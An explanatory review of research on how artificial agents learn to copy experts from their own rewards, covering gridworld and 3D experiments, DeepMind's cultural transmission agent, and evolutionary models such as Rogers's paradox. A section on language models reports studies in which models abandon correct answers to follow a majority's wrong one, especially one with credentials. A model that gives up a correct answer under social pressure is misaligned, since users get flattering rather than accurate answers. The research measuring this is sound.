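Behaviour cloning is not payoff maximisation, because its loss falls whenever the learner becomes more like the expert, even if the expert's action earns nothing. For example, the loss is 0.69 when the learner gives the expert's action a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 when the probability is 0.9. The method usually also requires a record of what the expert saw and did, expressed as observations and actions the learner itself could have, so the engineers have solved the correspondence problem in advance.

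Some programs seek their own reward but have a built-in rule for using others' choices. In *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*, Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026) describe a learner that sees which options others choose but not what they earn. Its algorithm includes a way of judging whose choices are worth using. The learner therefore has the ability to learn from others from the start, and they contrast it with agents in other work that acquire this ability through training. Keßler and colleagues also wrote copying rules into their learners.

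### Following an expert to a hidden goal

In 2017 Borsa and colleagues reported the first clear case of agents that learned to follow an expert with no such rule and no reward for following. They used the two-room task in which the expert knows which of the eight corners holds the goal. The program picked the corner at the start of each episode. After reaching the goal, the expert reappeared at a random place and went there again, so a learner that missed one demonstration soon got another. The researchers used a standard algorithm that learns a policy along with a prediction of future reward, and trained learners with and without the expert, and with and without the goal marked on their map.

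The expert did not help learners that could see the goal, not even by speeding up their learning. At first, learners that could not see the goal did no better with an expert than without one. Later in training, those with an expert began to use it and reached the goal much sooner. The delay makes sense if a learner must first find some goals on its own, because it needs the rewards from those goals to learn that following the expert brings rewards sooner.

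The researchers then added rooms. In the largest world, solitary learners that could not see the goal sometimes failed to find it at all, but learners that had trained with an expert in smaller worlds found it in nearly every episode almost from the start.

In a harder version, the learner saw only a small area around itself and had to keep up with the expert to benefit from it. The expert did not help in a single room, which the learner could see almost entirely. It did help in larger worlds, even when the goal was visible from nearby, because its route showed the learner where to look. The trained learners found the expert, got as close to it as possible and followed it to the goal. They could do this in a world of nine rooms without further training.

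Without the expert, the learners went to a goal if one was in view, but otherwise stayed in the room where they had started, apparently waiting for the expert. They had trained in these rooms but learned little about them, because following the expert had made that knowledge unnecessary. The researchers fixed this by hiding the expert with a probability of 25% at first, then 50% after 250,000 steps, then 75%, and finally 100%. By the end, the learners could find the goal alone.

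These agents copied where the expert went without copying its individual movements. In one variant, the expert could move only up, down, left and right, while the learner could also move diagonally. The learner still followed the expert, but more than half its moves were diagonal. A simulated four-legged robot also learned to stay near an expert whose body was a rolling ball, though the robot could not have matched the ball's movements.

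### Learning what another's reward means

In the 2019 version of their work, Borsa and colleagues describe an experiment that makes it unlikely that learners follow an expert because of a hidden bias towards doing what others do. The world held two fruits that only the expert could tell apart. One gave the learner +1 and the expert −1, and the other did the reverse. A learner with memory came to watch which fruit the expert headed for and take the other one. Miller and Dollard's rats had likewise learned to turn away from the leader when doing so brought food.

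Another experiment comes very close to vicarious reinforcement. This time the same fruit was good for both, giving +1, and the other gave −0.1. The expert could not tell them apart either, so it tried one at random. The expert then briefly turned red or white, depending on whether it had chosen well. A learner with memory eventually stopped guessing. It waited for the expert to eat, saw the colour and went straight to the good fruit. It learned to do this even though the advantage was fairly small. Guessing would have lowered its reward by only 0.05 on average, since half of its guesses would have been right, plus the time for a detour after a wrong one.

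The learner's next action depends on whether it has just seen another agent rewarded or punished, which fits Bandura's definition of vicarious reinforcement. The two colours had no meaning for the learner at the start of training. It learned what they meant from its own rewards, just as Cigales proposed that children learn what praise for a classmate means for them. The experiment shows that a learner can acquire the effect from its own rewards even when others' rewards add nothing to them, though it doesn't show that children acquire it this way.

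### When a wrong turn is expensive

In these experiments, a learner could always get rewards without the expert. Ndousse and colleagues made this much harder with a task called Goal Cycle, in which an agent moves around a 13 by 13 grid with obstacles and three identical goals. It earns +1 for the first goal it reaches, whichever that is, then +1 for each goal it visits in the correct order and −1.5 for each one it visits out of order. Nothing on the grid shows the order, so finding it means risking a penalty.

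The learner shared the grid with two experts and saw the area around itself as a small image. The experts had no secret information, but they had become good at working out the order with few mistakes after training with penalties that started low and gradually rose. They turned from red towards blue as they collected rewards, and back to red after a penalty, so the learner could see how well they were doing. The researchers left open whether agents could manage without this cue.

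The researchers used PPO, a common algorithm that directly adjusts the probabilities of actions, to train five learners with the experts present. None solved the task. Each went to one goal, collected its +1 and stopped.

Ndousse and colleagues explain such failures with their example of the key and the door, in which a learner without reward gains nothing from a demonstration. For learners of this kind, that follows from the equation for how the network changes:

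$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{t} R_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is all the adjustable numbers in the network. For each step $t$, the term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change to those numbers that would most increase the probability of the action taken. $R_t$, the discounted reward that followed, determines how much of that change the learner makes. A demonstration enters the equation only through $s_t$, so in an episode without reward, when every $R_t$ is 0, the update is zero whatever the demonstration showed.

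A learner that estimates values has a brief advantage. Its network starts with small random values, and each update compares the value of one situation with that of the next, so it learns some connections between successive situations even without reward. If there is still no reward, all the values fall to 0 and this learning stops too.

The derivation assumes a task with no reward until the very end. In Goal Cycle the first goal always pays, so the learner does get some reward, and the equation alone can't explain why it never gets further. The penalty supplies the missing step. After the first goal, two others remain, and a learner that picks one at random is right half the time. Its average reward is

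0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1.5) = −0.25

so it learns to keep away from goals once it has visited one. From then on, every reward after the first goal is 0, and the equation applies to the rest of the episode. The experts go round and round in the correct order in front of a learner that can no longer gain anything from watching them.

Following an expert would have earned the learner a high reward. The learner comes out ahead if it is right more than 60% of the time, since 0.6 × 1 = 0.4 × 1.5. It would break even by following an expert that knew the order on a fifth of its moves to a new goal and guessed on the rest. But the learner starts with no tendency to follow, and it gives up on goals before developing one.

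### Predicting the next view

Ndousse and colleagues then gave the learner a second task. From its current view and its action, the network also had to predict its next view, and training reduced the average error:

$$L_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \left| s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1} \right|$$

where $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is the predicted view and $T$ the number of steps. This error is rarely 0, so the network keeps changing even in an episode without reward. If an expert is in view, the network can predict the next image well only by anticipating where the expert will move. Predicting and choosing actions share most of the network, so whatever it learns about experts becomes available when it chooses. The choice itself still depends on the learner's own rewards.

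With this addition, most of the five runs ended up scoring higher than the experts, while the others failed completely. The caption to the training curves gives the number as four out of five, but for a different condition, in which the network only had to reproduce its current view. This looks like a labelling mistake, because in the text the result belongs to the prediction runs, and the same label appears on a plot of prediction errors. Reproducing the current view also helped, though less. Perhaps registering that the experts are there is enough to help, and predicting their movements makes them easier to use.

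Five learners with the prediction task but no experts all failed, so prediction alone doesn't solve Goal Cycle.

The successful learners beat the experts by waiting at the start of an episode while an expert tried the goals and incurred any penalties, then following once the expert had found the order. Behaviour cloning could not have produced this, because an exact copy of an expert also copies the search that incurs penalties. With less skilled experts, the learners still did better than solitary ones, but only one of the five outperformed the experts.

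They also tested the learners without further training in three new worlds, each with its own experts. One had four goals, which allow six possible orders instead of two. In the other two, the agent had to find a single goal, either in a set of four rooms or in a maze. The learners that had come to rely on experts used the new experts and did much better than learners trained alone. Learners trained by behaviour cloning did worse in all three worlds than the three-goal experts they had copied, and those experts collected large penalties in the world with four goals. Learning to follow experts can therefore be useful in more places than copying one expert's behaviour, which is tied to the place where that expert learned it.

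Like Borsa's agents, these became dependent on the experts. One learner could solve the task alone early in training, but after about 500,000 episodes it performed worse without experts and avoided exploring when none was present. If the researchers switched at that point to a mixture of 75% solitary and 25% shared episodes, it remained able to solve the task both with experts and alone. It then did better alone than learners that had always trained alone, because those had never found the order.

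When Ndousse and colleagues removed the penalty, agents did not come to rely on the experts. Without the penalty, choosing the next goal at random earns +0.5 on average, and agents soon learn the order by trial and error. The penalty therefore makes following the experts worthwhile, but it also drives a plain learner away from the goals before it can discover this.

The prediction task rewards accurate forecasts of everything in view, including walls, and nothing marks the experts as agents. It doesn't directly reward copying, since a learner can forecast an expert perfectly and still ignore it. But it does force the network to represent other agents before they have brought it any reward, which plain reward learning never did here.

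### An open world with little to copy

Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, tried the same approach in a game much like Minecraft. Four agents gather wood and stone, make tools, fight zombies and find food. Each agent gets +1 for each new achievement, up to 22, and a small reward or penalty for gaining or losing health. Many achievements depend on earlier ones, so a beginner could learn a lot from watching a player who already knows how to make a pickaxe.

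The researchers put a learner in a world with trained experts and varied how long it could see them. In the control condition, the experts were still there but invisible. Agents can use each other's crafting tables, so this controlled for any benefit a learner got from an expert's table without learning from its behaviour. Some learners also had to predict what they would see of the other players.

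| What the learner could see | Achievements, plain learner | Achievements, with prediction task |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | 15.44 | not tested |
| Experts for the first 50 steps | 14.68 | 15.12 |
| Experts throughout | 14.44 | 15.44 |

The experts themselves averaged 15.84. To summarise the results, Ye and colleagues use a score that researchers at DeepMind devised, which averages the gain from seeing experts all the time and part of the time, as a fraction of the experts' own score. For the plain learner it is

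½ × (14.44 − 15.44)/15.84 + ½ × (14.68 − 15.44)/15.84 = −0.056

and with the prediction task it is −0.010. (The table's caption has these two the wrong way round; the text has them right.) The uncertainty is about 0.08 in both cases, so neither score differs from zero.

This null result is weak because learners had little to gain from seeing the experts. A learner that couldn't see them already reached 97% of their score. If seeing them had brought it up to their level, the gain would have been only (15.84 − 15.44)/15.84, or 0.025, far too small to detect with an uncertainty of 0.08. An effect would have been detectable only if learners had clearly outperformed the experts, as in Goal Cycle.

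The study also lacks a learner that had the prediction task but could not see experts. In another experiment, where four agents learned together from scratch, adding the prediction task lowered most achievement rates. The task might have lowered performance here too, hiding a benefit from watching experts.

Another explanation, from Ye and colleagues, is that the agents seldom saw each other. In worlds without experts, agents did not stay close together of their own accord. When the researchers gave them a bonus for staying within sight of others, they learned to do so but earned fewer achievements. Staying close takes time away from exploring and means sharing nearby resources. An agent that can't yet learn from its neighbours has no reason to stay close to them, and if it keeps away, it won't learn from them later either.

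The agents did benefit from each other in another way. More than 90% of the times an agent used a crafting table, another agent had built it. If the four agents chose tables at random, we would expect 75%. Using another agent's table saves the wood needed to build one, much as a half-opened pine cone saves a young rat some of the work, and neither the agent nor the rat has to copy to benefit.

### Plain learners that did discover copying

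The failure of the plain algorithm in Goal Cycle might suggest that agents always need a prediction task. Several experiments show that they don't.

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, used the same algorithm, PPO, and a network with memory, and rewarded each agent only for its own success. In their simplest task, an agent guesses the digits of a hidden sequence, earning +1 for each correct digit and −1 for each wrong one. They trained one generation of agents, then trained new agents from scratch that could see the best agent of the previous generation, but less and less often as training went on. The second generation outperformed an agent that had trained alone for five times as long as one generation.

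In another version, the agents first trained beside a helper that knew the answers but made deliberate mistakes. They then faced new sequences with only the best of the previous generation to watch, and still improved from one generation to the next. Agents did not learn to use others if the helper had made too many mistakes. When it had made too few, they relied on it and did not learn to find things out for themselves, so later generations improved less. Cook and colleagues point out that this is the reverse of imitation learning, where better demonstrations give better results. An agent trained on its own rewards learns how much to rely on others, and training with a helper that is nearly always right leads it to rely on them too much.

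In *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (2026), simulated foragers could perceive only one another, and each learned only from the efficiency of its own search. They came to gather in groups, using their neighbours' success as a sign of where to look. This change happened abruptly once they could see far enough.

Ha and Jeong give the most detailed account of how copying develops. They say they aimed to maximise the overall payoff, but they rewarded each agent for its own solution. Each of 100 agents held a string of 15 zeros and ones, and a hidden formula turned the string into a payoff. At every step, an agent saw the strings and payoffs of three others and produced a new string, which replaced its old one if it had a higher payoff. The network also received each payoff's rank and how common each string was, with no indication of what these numbers meant.

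At first the agents ignored their neighbours and produced random strings. After about 1,500 rounds of training they began to copy the most common string they saw, and after about 2,500 they copied the best one instead. In the end they copied the best neighbour only if it was doing better than they were, and otherwise searched at random. Their average payoff was 83.0, compared with 77.5 for the best of twelve strategies the researchers wrote by hand.

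This is good evidence that ordinary reward learning can produce copying, though it took more experience than any individual could have. All 100 agents shared one network, which learned from all of their rewards.

Rewarding agents for the group's average payoff instead of their own prevented them from learning to copy, even though copying helps the group. When one agent in a hundred improves its own payoff by 10, the average rises by only 0.1, which is hard to notice among all the other changes. Agents also failed to learn copying if the formula stayed the same throughout training, because they memorised the best string and no longer needed to copy their neighbours.

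Ha and Jeong found a failure resembling the one in Goal Cycle. In their standard task, the payoff is the average of 15 contributions, one for each digit, and each contribution depends on seven digits. When they raised this to eleven, the agents were still producing random strings after nearly 4,500 rounds. Agents that began with a version in which each contribution depended on three digits, then switched to the eleven-digit version, learned to copy without difficulty. The obstacle was evidently discovering copying, since agents that had discovered it could use it in the harder task.

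A likely reason is that imperfect copying brings so little reward there. A beginner does not copy a whole string at once, and might match 12 of a successful neighbour's 15 digits. About 48% of its contributions would be the same as the neighbour's with the easy formula, compared with about 12% with the standard one and less than 1% with the hard one. With the hard formula, a nearly correct string therefore gets hardly more reward than a random one, and the agent's rewards provide almost no incentive to match the last three digits.

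## What had to be supplied before artificial agents copied reliably?

In the hardest version of their task, Ha and Jeong's agents discovered copying only if they had started on an easier version. So a learner may need help from its engineers that isn't part of its reward. DeepMind's cultural transmission agent is the best case for studying this help, because the team removed the help piece by piece. The team uses "cultural transmission" to mean picking up behaviour from another player and continuing it after that player has gone.

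Bhoopchand and colleagues write that an agent can learn to copy "purely from individual reward", provided that there are knowledgeable players to learn from and the agent has certain biases in what it represents and experiences. The team supplied a memory, an expert, periods without the expert, an extra training objective for locating the other player, and tasks that changed with the agent's progress.

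### The task

The task is a three-dimensional version of Goal Cycle, set in a simulated landscape with at least four coloured spheres as the goals. The agent loses 1 point instead of 1.5 for entering a sphere out of order, and then continues as if that sphere had been its first. It can follow the cycle in either direction. The spheres' positions and order vary between episodes, so memorising one route is not enough. The expert is a simple bot that has the correct order from the start.

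An agent without an expert has to guess. With five spheres, two of the other four are next to the first one in the cycle, so a random choice of second sphere is right half the time and scores zero on average. After a correct guess, the agent has to keep going in the same direction, so only one of the three unvisited spheres is correct and another random choice loses a third of a point on average. Guessing helps only if the agent uses its mistakes to work out the order, after which it can collect a point per sphere for the rest of the episode. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the DeepMind team's earlier account of the work, the bot averaged 23.5 points in one five-sphere game.

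The agent perceives its surroundings through 196 beams that spread out in all directions. Each beam gives the distance to the nearest object and the object's type, such as sphere, obstacle or player. The agent therefore doesn't have to learn to tell players from obstacles.

### A score for copying

To measure how much an agent gains from an expert, the team compared its results under three conditions. Let $E$ be the expert's own score in an episode. Let $A_{\text{full}}$ be the agent's score when the expert is there throughout, $A_{\text{half}}$ its score when the expert leaves halfway through, and $A_{\text{solo}}$ its score alone. The cultural transmission score is

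$$CT = \frac{(A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{solo}}) + (A_{\text{half}} - A_{\text{solo}})}{2E}$$

If the expert earns 20 points, five different agents might do as follows.

| What the agent does | Expert throughout | Expert for half | No expert | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the expert and earns nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows, but remembers nothing | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows, then remembers the route | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
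| Follows and remembers imperfectly | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Finds the order for itself | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

An agent that only follows the expert gets 0.5 from the first bracket and 0.25 from the second, because it stops earning when the expert leaves. An agent that also remembers gets 0.5 from each.

The score is ambiguous in two ways. As the team acknowledges, a score of 0.75 could come from perfect following or from a mixture of imperfect following and imperfect memory. A score of 0 could come from an agent that cannot do the task or from one that no longer needs help with it. Readers therefore also need to know how many points the agent earned.

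The DeepMind team tested one trained agent under all three conditions. Ye and colleagues used the same formula in their Minecraft-like game but trained separate agents for each condition, so their score measures whether seeing experts during training improves performance. An agent that learned a lot from experts and then became independent could score well above 0 on their version but would score 0 on DeepMind's.

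### From following to independence

The team first trained the agent in a small, flat world with four spheres and tracked its CT score. At first the agent learned to move and explore, but its reward improved little. Its CT score rose to 0.75 when it began to follow the bot, and to nearly 1 when it could also remember the route.

In the fourth phase, when the agent could find the order by experimenting, CT fell back towards 0 while the agent's reward kept rising. The agent did better than the bot, which passes through the centre of each sphere although touching the edge is enough.

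Copying was useful while the agent had no better way to find the order, and the agent relied on it less once it had one, as we would expect from a learner that values copying only for its payoff. An agent with a built-in reward for resembling the bot would have had a reason to keep following it.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

The team then trained versions of the agent that each lacked an ingredient, with ten runs per version. Most of these comparisons used a nearly empty world with five spheres. The last column of the table shows where each ingredient falls on the first section's list of what may be built into a learner.

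| What the team left out | What happened | Place on the list |
|---|---|---|
| The expert | The agent scored 0 and avoided the spheres | Visibility of others (item 1) |
| Memory | The agent scored 0 | None, because memory is a general ability |
| The objective for locating the other player | The agent scored 0 | A push to attend to others (item 3) |
| Periods without the expert | The agent followed, but could not continue alone | None, because they belong to the surroundings |
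| Tasks that gradually became harder | The agent hardly learned in complex worlds | None, because they belong to the surroundings |

Agents without an expert learned to avoid the spheres altogether, even though the first one always gives a reward. Ndousse's learners had at least collected that first reward.

An agent without memory could not even follow the bot, which is surprising because the bot shows the way at every moment. It failed possibly because the beams are about 26 degrees apart around the horizon, so a distant bot can slip between them. An agent with memory can keep track of a bot it has briefly lost. A single view also doesn't show which way the bot is moving.

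The agents needed periods without the expert bot to learn to remember a route, but not to learn to copy one. Agents that always had the bot beside them still learned to follow it, and at first they earned more than agents that sometimes had to manage alone. They failed only when the bot left.

Copying didn't require gradually harder tasks either, since the agent in the small, flat world learned to follow and remember without them. They mattered in larger worlds with bumpy ground and obstacles. An agent that started in the hardest of these worlds barely learned. One that trained on a random mixture of easy and hard worlds reached about half the CT of the agent whose tasks became harder step by step.

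The team supplied nothing from items 4 or 5 on the list. The agent got no reward for resembling the bot or for the bot's success, and its program contained no rule to copy. It is less clear whether the team supplied item 2, the ability to match another's actions. The team argues that the agent must solve the correspondence problem, because it sees another body move and has to produce movements of its own. But they measured whether it visited the spheres in the same order as the bot, which it can do with any movements that take it to the same places. In this report's terms, the agent copies a route and does not need to imitate.

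Bhoopchand and colleagues also could not tell whether the agent remembers a path through the landscape or the order of the spheres. They suggest moving the spheres when the expert leaves but keeping their order. An agent that had learned only a path would then go to the wrong places.

### Human demonstrators and two equally good routes

An agent trained with one bot might have learned to exploit that bot's peculiarities, so the team also tested the agent with human demonstrations in worlds it had not trained in. A researcher who knew the right order recorded each task alone, and the team replayed the recording beside the agent. Unlike the bot, the researcher took a few seconds to get oriented and did not repeat the exact path on each round.

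In flat worlds with four spheres, the agent reached a CT of 0.85 with these demonstrations. It did less well with five spheres. In another test, the demonstrator was present for the first 900 steps and absent for the next 8,100. The agent kept doing well for several more 900-step stretches, although its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps. These results show that the agent can copy a demonstrator other than the bot, but not that it can copy people in general, since all the demonstrations came from one person. They were also recorded, so the person could not react to the agent as a live companion would.

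The agent could also score highly without copying, if the presence of another player made it explore more boldly and it then found the order for itself. To rule this out, the team used the two-action test from research on animals such as kea. Both directions round the cycle earn the same reward, and the expert demonstrated only one. An agent that found the order for itself should have gone the expert's way about half the time. Over 1,000 trials, the agent went the expert's way in every correct cycle it completed.

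This is strong evidence that the information came from the expert, but the agent doesn't need a preference for conformity to behave this way. An agent that turns round partway through a cycle enters a sphere out of order and loses a point, so once it has followed the expert for a few spheres, it earns the most by continuing in the same direction.

The agent also copied the bot's mistakes. If the bot demonstrated a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept repeating it after the bot had left. The agent's network receives its latest reward as an input, so it had the information it needed to detect the penalties. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute this failure to training with near-perfect experts. Checking whether the expert was right would have earned the agent no extra reward during training, so it learned from its payoffs to copy but not when to stop. The researchers expect that training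 with unreliable experts, or with experts that have different goals, would make the agent more selective.

### Does an objective for locating others count as design?

The ingredient that most threatens the claim about reward is the extra training objective, which the team calls an attention loss. From its memory and its current action, the network has to estimate where the other player is relative to itself. If $p$ is the true position and $\hat{p}$ the estimate, training reduces the combined quantity

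$$L = L_{\text{reward}} + 10\,|p - \hat{p}|$$

where $L_{\text{reward}}$ is the part that makes rewarding actions more likely. The second part is 0 when the agent is alone. The true position comes from a separate sensor that the network never receives as an input, so the agent can do without that sensor after training.

Someone who thinks reward explains the copying can point out that the attention loss does not depend on how the agent responds to the bot. An agent that always knew where the bot was and ran the other way would do just as well on it as one that followed the bot. The fourth phase of training supports this argument, because the agent stopped depending on the bot even though the attention loss still applied. If the loss itself had made the agent follow the bot, the agent should have kept following it.

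However, without this loss the agent did not copy. It ignored the bot, although the bot was in view and following it would have earned a high reward. The loss is also more specific than the prediction task that Ndousse and colleagues used, which covered everything in view, including walls. The DeepMind team had the agent locate only the other player. They also tried different weights for the loss, found that a higher weight made the agent more attentive to the expert and better at learning from it, and chose 10. Copying was therefore one of the behaviors they tuned the program to produce.

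Bhoopchand and colleagues also looked at what the loss changes inside the network. They trained a classifier to tell from the agent's memory whether the expert bot was present. They report in their supplement that the classifier relied almost entirely on a few of the memory's 512 units, which they call social neurons. An agent trained without the loss had none by the same test. Before reward could strengthen a habit of following the bot, the network needed some internal record of it, and reward alone did not produce one.

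In simpler environments, reward alone can apparently teach agents to use others' behaviour. Cook and colleagues trained agents to do so "without any additional losses". In one of their tasks, an agent saw nine squares of a grid at a time, so another agent in view took up a ninth of what it saw. In DeepMind's environment, a distant bot may register on only one of an agent's 196 sensor beams, or on none. Bhoopchand and colleagues expect that the need for an attention loss depends on how much the expert stands out, and that a simpler environment or a more powerful learning algorithm might make it unnecessary.

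The engineers seem to have supplied a tendency to notice the expert, which is less than a rule to copy but more than "purely from individual reward" suggests. The agent's rewards then seem to have determined how it responded to the expert. A further experiment could test this by training the same agent, with the same attention loss, beside a bot that always goes the wrong way. If this account is right, the agent should learn to ignore the bot or avoid its choices. If it followed the bot anyway, the loss would be doing more than directing attention.

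### Who chose the tasks?

The schedule of tasks raises a different difficulty, because it depended on how much the agent copied. The team's program varied seven features of the training, including the size of the world, the density of obstacles, the speed of the bot and how often the bot came and went. It widened a feature's range when CT, the measure of copying, rose above 0.85 and narrowed it when CT fell below 0.75. The agent's reward did not directly affect these changes.

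The tasks became harder as soon as the agent copied well, to prevent the fourth phase, in which the agent no longer needs the expert. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* says the tasks had to be difficult enough "so that social learning is always better than independence".

This resembles the training studies with children, in which adults made imitation rewarding. But Baer and his colleagues gave food for imitation itself, while DeepMind's agent earned the same point for a correct sphere however it had found the order. The DeepMind team changed how useful the expert was and kept the rule for earning rewards the same.

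The schedule also can't explain how the agent discovered copying. In the main training run, the agent spent about 100 hours in small, simple worlds before its CT rose above 0.75 and the tasks began to change. By then it had already learned to copy. The schedule sustained the copying and extended it to harder worlds. It is therefore needed to explain why this agent still copied at the end of its training, but not to explain whether reward can produce copying.

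Bhoopchand and colleagues chose starting conditions that helped with discovery. They say that their method assumes that the first reward is easy to find, all the goals are visible, episodes are short, no mistake is irreversible and the task requires no fine control of movement. Learners outside the laboratory often lack all of these advantages.

The agent also needed a great deal of experience. The main run lasted more than 300 hours at about four million steps an hour, which is at least 1.2 billion steps, or some 670,000 episodes. Bhoopchand and colleagues compare such training to evolution and individual development combined, rather than to a single childhood. On that comparison, a trained agent that meets a new expert is like an animal already inclined to copy. The agent acquired this inclination through its own rewards, but an animal might have inherited much of it.

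### Attention to others in animals

Bhoopchand and colleagues defend the attention loss on the grounds that people and many other animals have a similar bias. They cite experiments by Bardi, Regolin and Simion (2011, 2014) on newborn babies' sensitivity to biological motion, the way living things move. They also cite evidence that infants attend to faces from a very young age. If evolution supplies such a bias, an engineer who builds one into an agent has not given it an unfair advantage over a child.

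The comparison is reasonable but inexact. A baby that prefers faces turns towards them and so sees more of them. DeepMind's agent already senses in every direction, and the attention loss affects what its network records, not where it looks. The loss also corrects the network using the other player's exact position, and nobody corrects a baby this way. A baby may also get smiles from the adults she looks at, whereas the other player, a bot, never responds to the agent's attention.

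An animal also has many reasons to notice others, such as finding its mother, avoiding predators and later choosing a mate. Evolution could therefore have produced attention to others without any selection for copying, and animals could then have learned from their rewards that others are worth copying. This would fit Cecilia Heyes's view that general learning processes build the ability to imitate. The DeepMind team, by contrast, added the attention loss because they wanted an agent that would learn from others. Their experiment shows that attention and reward together can be enough for an agent to learn to copy, at least when it is copying routes, but it doesn't show which of the two an animal inherits.

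Two of the other ingredients occur naturally in childhood. Parents come and go, so a child has unplanned periods without an expert, and children have memories. It is harder to find a natural counterpart to the schedule, except where a parent or teacher adjusts tasks to what the child can do. A young animal whose parents don't do this has to learn from tasks as they come.

### Language models

Many language models now work in groups and see each other's answers, but developers first train them to predict text that people have written, which is behaviour cloning with the writers as the experts. That text includes many examples of people deferring to majorities, trusting specialists and giving way in arguments. A language model that agrees with the others in its group may therefore be reproducing what people do, even if it was never rewarded for agreeing.

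Large language models do copy. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) counts a response as conformity when a model that answers correctly alone switches to a majority's wrong answer. Models conformed more when the majority had credentials, whatever standing the experimenters had assigned to the model itself. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reports that models also show normative conformity, which in people means going along with a group to fit in. The importance of each influence varied greatly between models, and even an irrelevant attribute such as shirt colour could come to signal influence. Neither result shows where the tendency came from.

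A better approach is to measure the same models before and after reinforcement learning. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, did this with five models and a simulated quiz. They first recorded each model's own answer to a question. They then asked again, showing the model answers from simulated companions that supported or contradicted its own, along with a record of how often those companions had agreed with it before. Some versions of the training rewarded a model only for a correct final answer, and others also rewarded it for debating with itself in contrasting voices, but none rewarded agreement as such. The researchers also varied whether the training questions came with companions' answers.

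The models that performed best overall had trained with companions' answers in view, earned reward only for correct answers and been free to reason as they liked. However, Song and colleagues report in their abstract that these models were less robust to social influence than the originals, although in their introduction they describe robustness as maintained.

Even if robustness did fall, the models need not have become readier to copy. Song and colleagues define robustness as the percentage change in accuracy when companions' answers appear. Suppose a model keeps 80% of its right answers after seeing its companions' and corrects 30% of its wrong ones. If it is right half the time alone, its accuracy with companions is

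0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

which is a rise of 10%. If training makes it right 70% of the time alone, and it responds to companions exactly as before, its accuracy with them is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

which is a fall of 7%. The model now has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. The share of right answers kept and the share of wrong ones corrected, which the benchmark also measures, are therefore better guides to copying.

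The quiz also gave models little incentive to copy. A companion supported the model's answer a third of the time and otherwise contradicted it. Even when the model was wrong, a companion that contradicted it was right only half the time. A model that answers half the questions correctly will therefore, when its only companion disagrees, be right 50% of the time if it keeps its answer and 25% of the time if it switches. A model that learned only from these rewards should mostly have learned to keep its answers.

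A more direct experiment would follow the design that Schultner and colleagues used with people. Researchers could train two copies of one language model, one among companions that are usually right and the other among companions that are usually wrong, and reward both only for correct answers. If the first copy came to follow new companions more than the original model did, and the second less, reward would have changed how much the copies imitate others, though the original tendency would still have come from human text.

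## Does learned copying survive when everyone copies?

DeepMind's agent learned from a bot that already knew the route and never copied the agent. In a group where anyone may copy anyone, the payoff to copying depends on how many others copy, because somebody has to find out what works first. Morishita and Suzuki give the example of Adélie penguins, which wait to see whether a predator appears when the first one dives. Waiting is safer for each penguin, but if they all waited, none would learn whether the water was safe.

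### How far copying spreads

The anthropologist Alan Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, worked out how common copying would become in an imaginary species. The species' environment is in one of two states, and a different behaviour suits each. An animal's fitness, its success in leaving offspring, is $w+b$ if its behaviour suits the current state and $w-b$ if it doesn't. In each generation, a disturbance occurs with probability $u$, after which either state is equally likely.

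Some animals learn individually. They always find the right behaviour, but finding it costs them $bc$, so their fitness is

$$w_I = w + b(1-c)$$

The others copy a random member of the previous generation, who may also have been a copier. If $p$ is the proportion of copiers, the chance that an individual learner worked out the behaviour exactly $\tau$ generations ago is $p^{\tau-1}(1-p)$. The chance that no disturbance has happened since is $(1-u)^{\tau}$. After a disturbance, an old behaviour is as likely to be wrong as right, so on average it adds nothing. If copying itself is free, adding up the benefit over all values of $\tau$ gives

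$$w_S = w + b\,\frac{(1-p)(1-u)}{1-p(1-u)}$$

Suppose $w$ and $b$ are both 1, $c$ is 0.5 and $u$ is 0.2. An individual learner's fitness is then 1.5, whatever the others do. A copier's fitness depends on how many copiers there are:

| Proportion of copiers | Fitness of a copier |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.80 |
| 50% | 1.67 |
| 75% | 1.50 |
| 90% | 1.29 |
| All | 1.00 |

Copiers leave more offspring than individual learners when they make up less than 75% of the population and fewer when they make up more, so their share settles at 75%. Everyone's fitness is then 1.5, the same as before anyone copied. Copiers avoid the fitness loss from individual learning but lose the same amount by choosing the wrong behaviour a quarter of the time.

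Researchers call this Rogers's paradox. *The Evolution of Social Learning Strategies* (2009) describes copiers as "information scroungers", who get information with little effort but risk it being out of date.

Rogers's animals inherit their way of learning, but the argument should also hold for individuals who learn from their own payoffs. If copying gives Julia a higher payoff than finding things out for herself, she will copy more. As others do the same, the payoff from copying falls until it has no advantage left. Julia's payoffs reflect what she gains from copying, but not the information she no longer provides to others.

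### Copying selectively

Rogers's copiers copy anyone and never check whether the behaviour works. Rogers noted that his model left out things that might make copying more useful, such as copying successful individuals, improving on what one copies, and deciding how to learn according to the quality of the available information. According to *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game*, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued that his result is not a paradox if the only benefit of copying is avoiding the burden of learning for oneself.

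Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical Social Learning*, proposed a solution in which individuals copy first and then learn for themselves if the copied behaviour is unsatisfactory. In the numerical example, if every animal does this and can tell whether a behaviour works without losing fitness, the whole previous generation ended up with the right behaviour. There is only a 10% chance that the state of the surroundings has changed since then, because half of all disturbances leave it as it was. An animal therefore loses 0.5 fitness by learning for itself only one time in ten, and its average fitness is 2 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 1.95.

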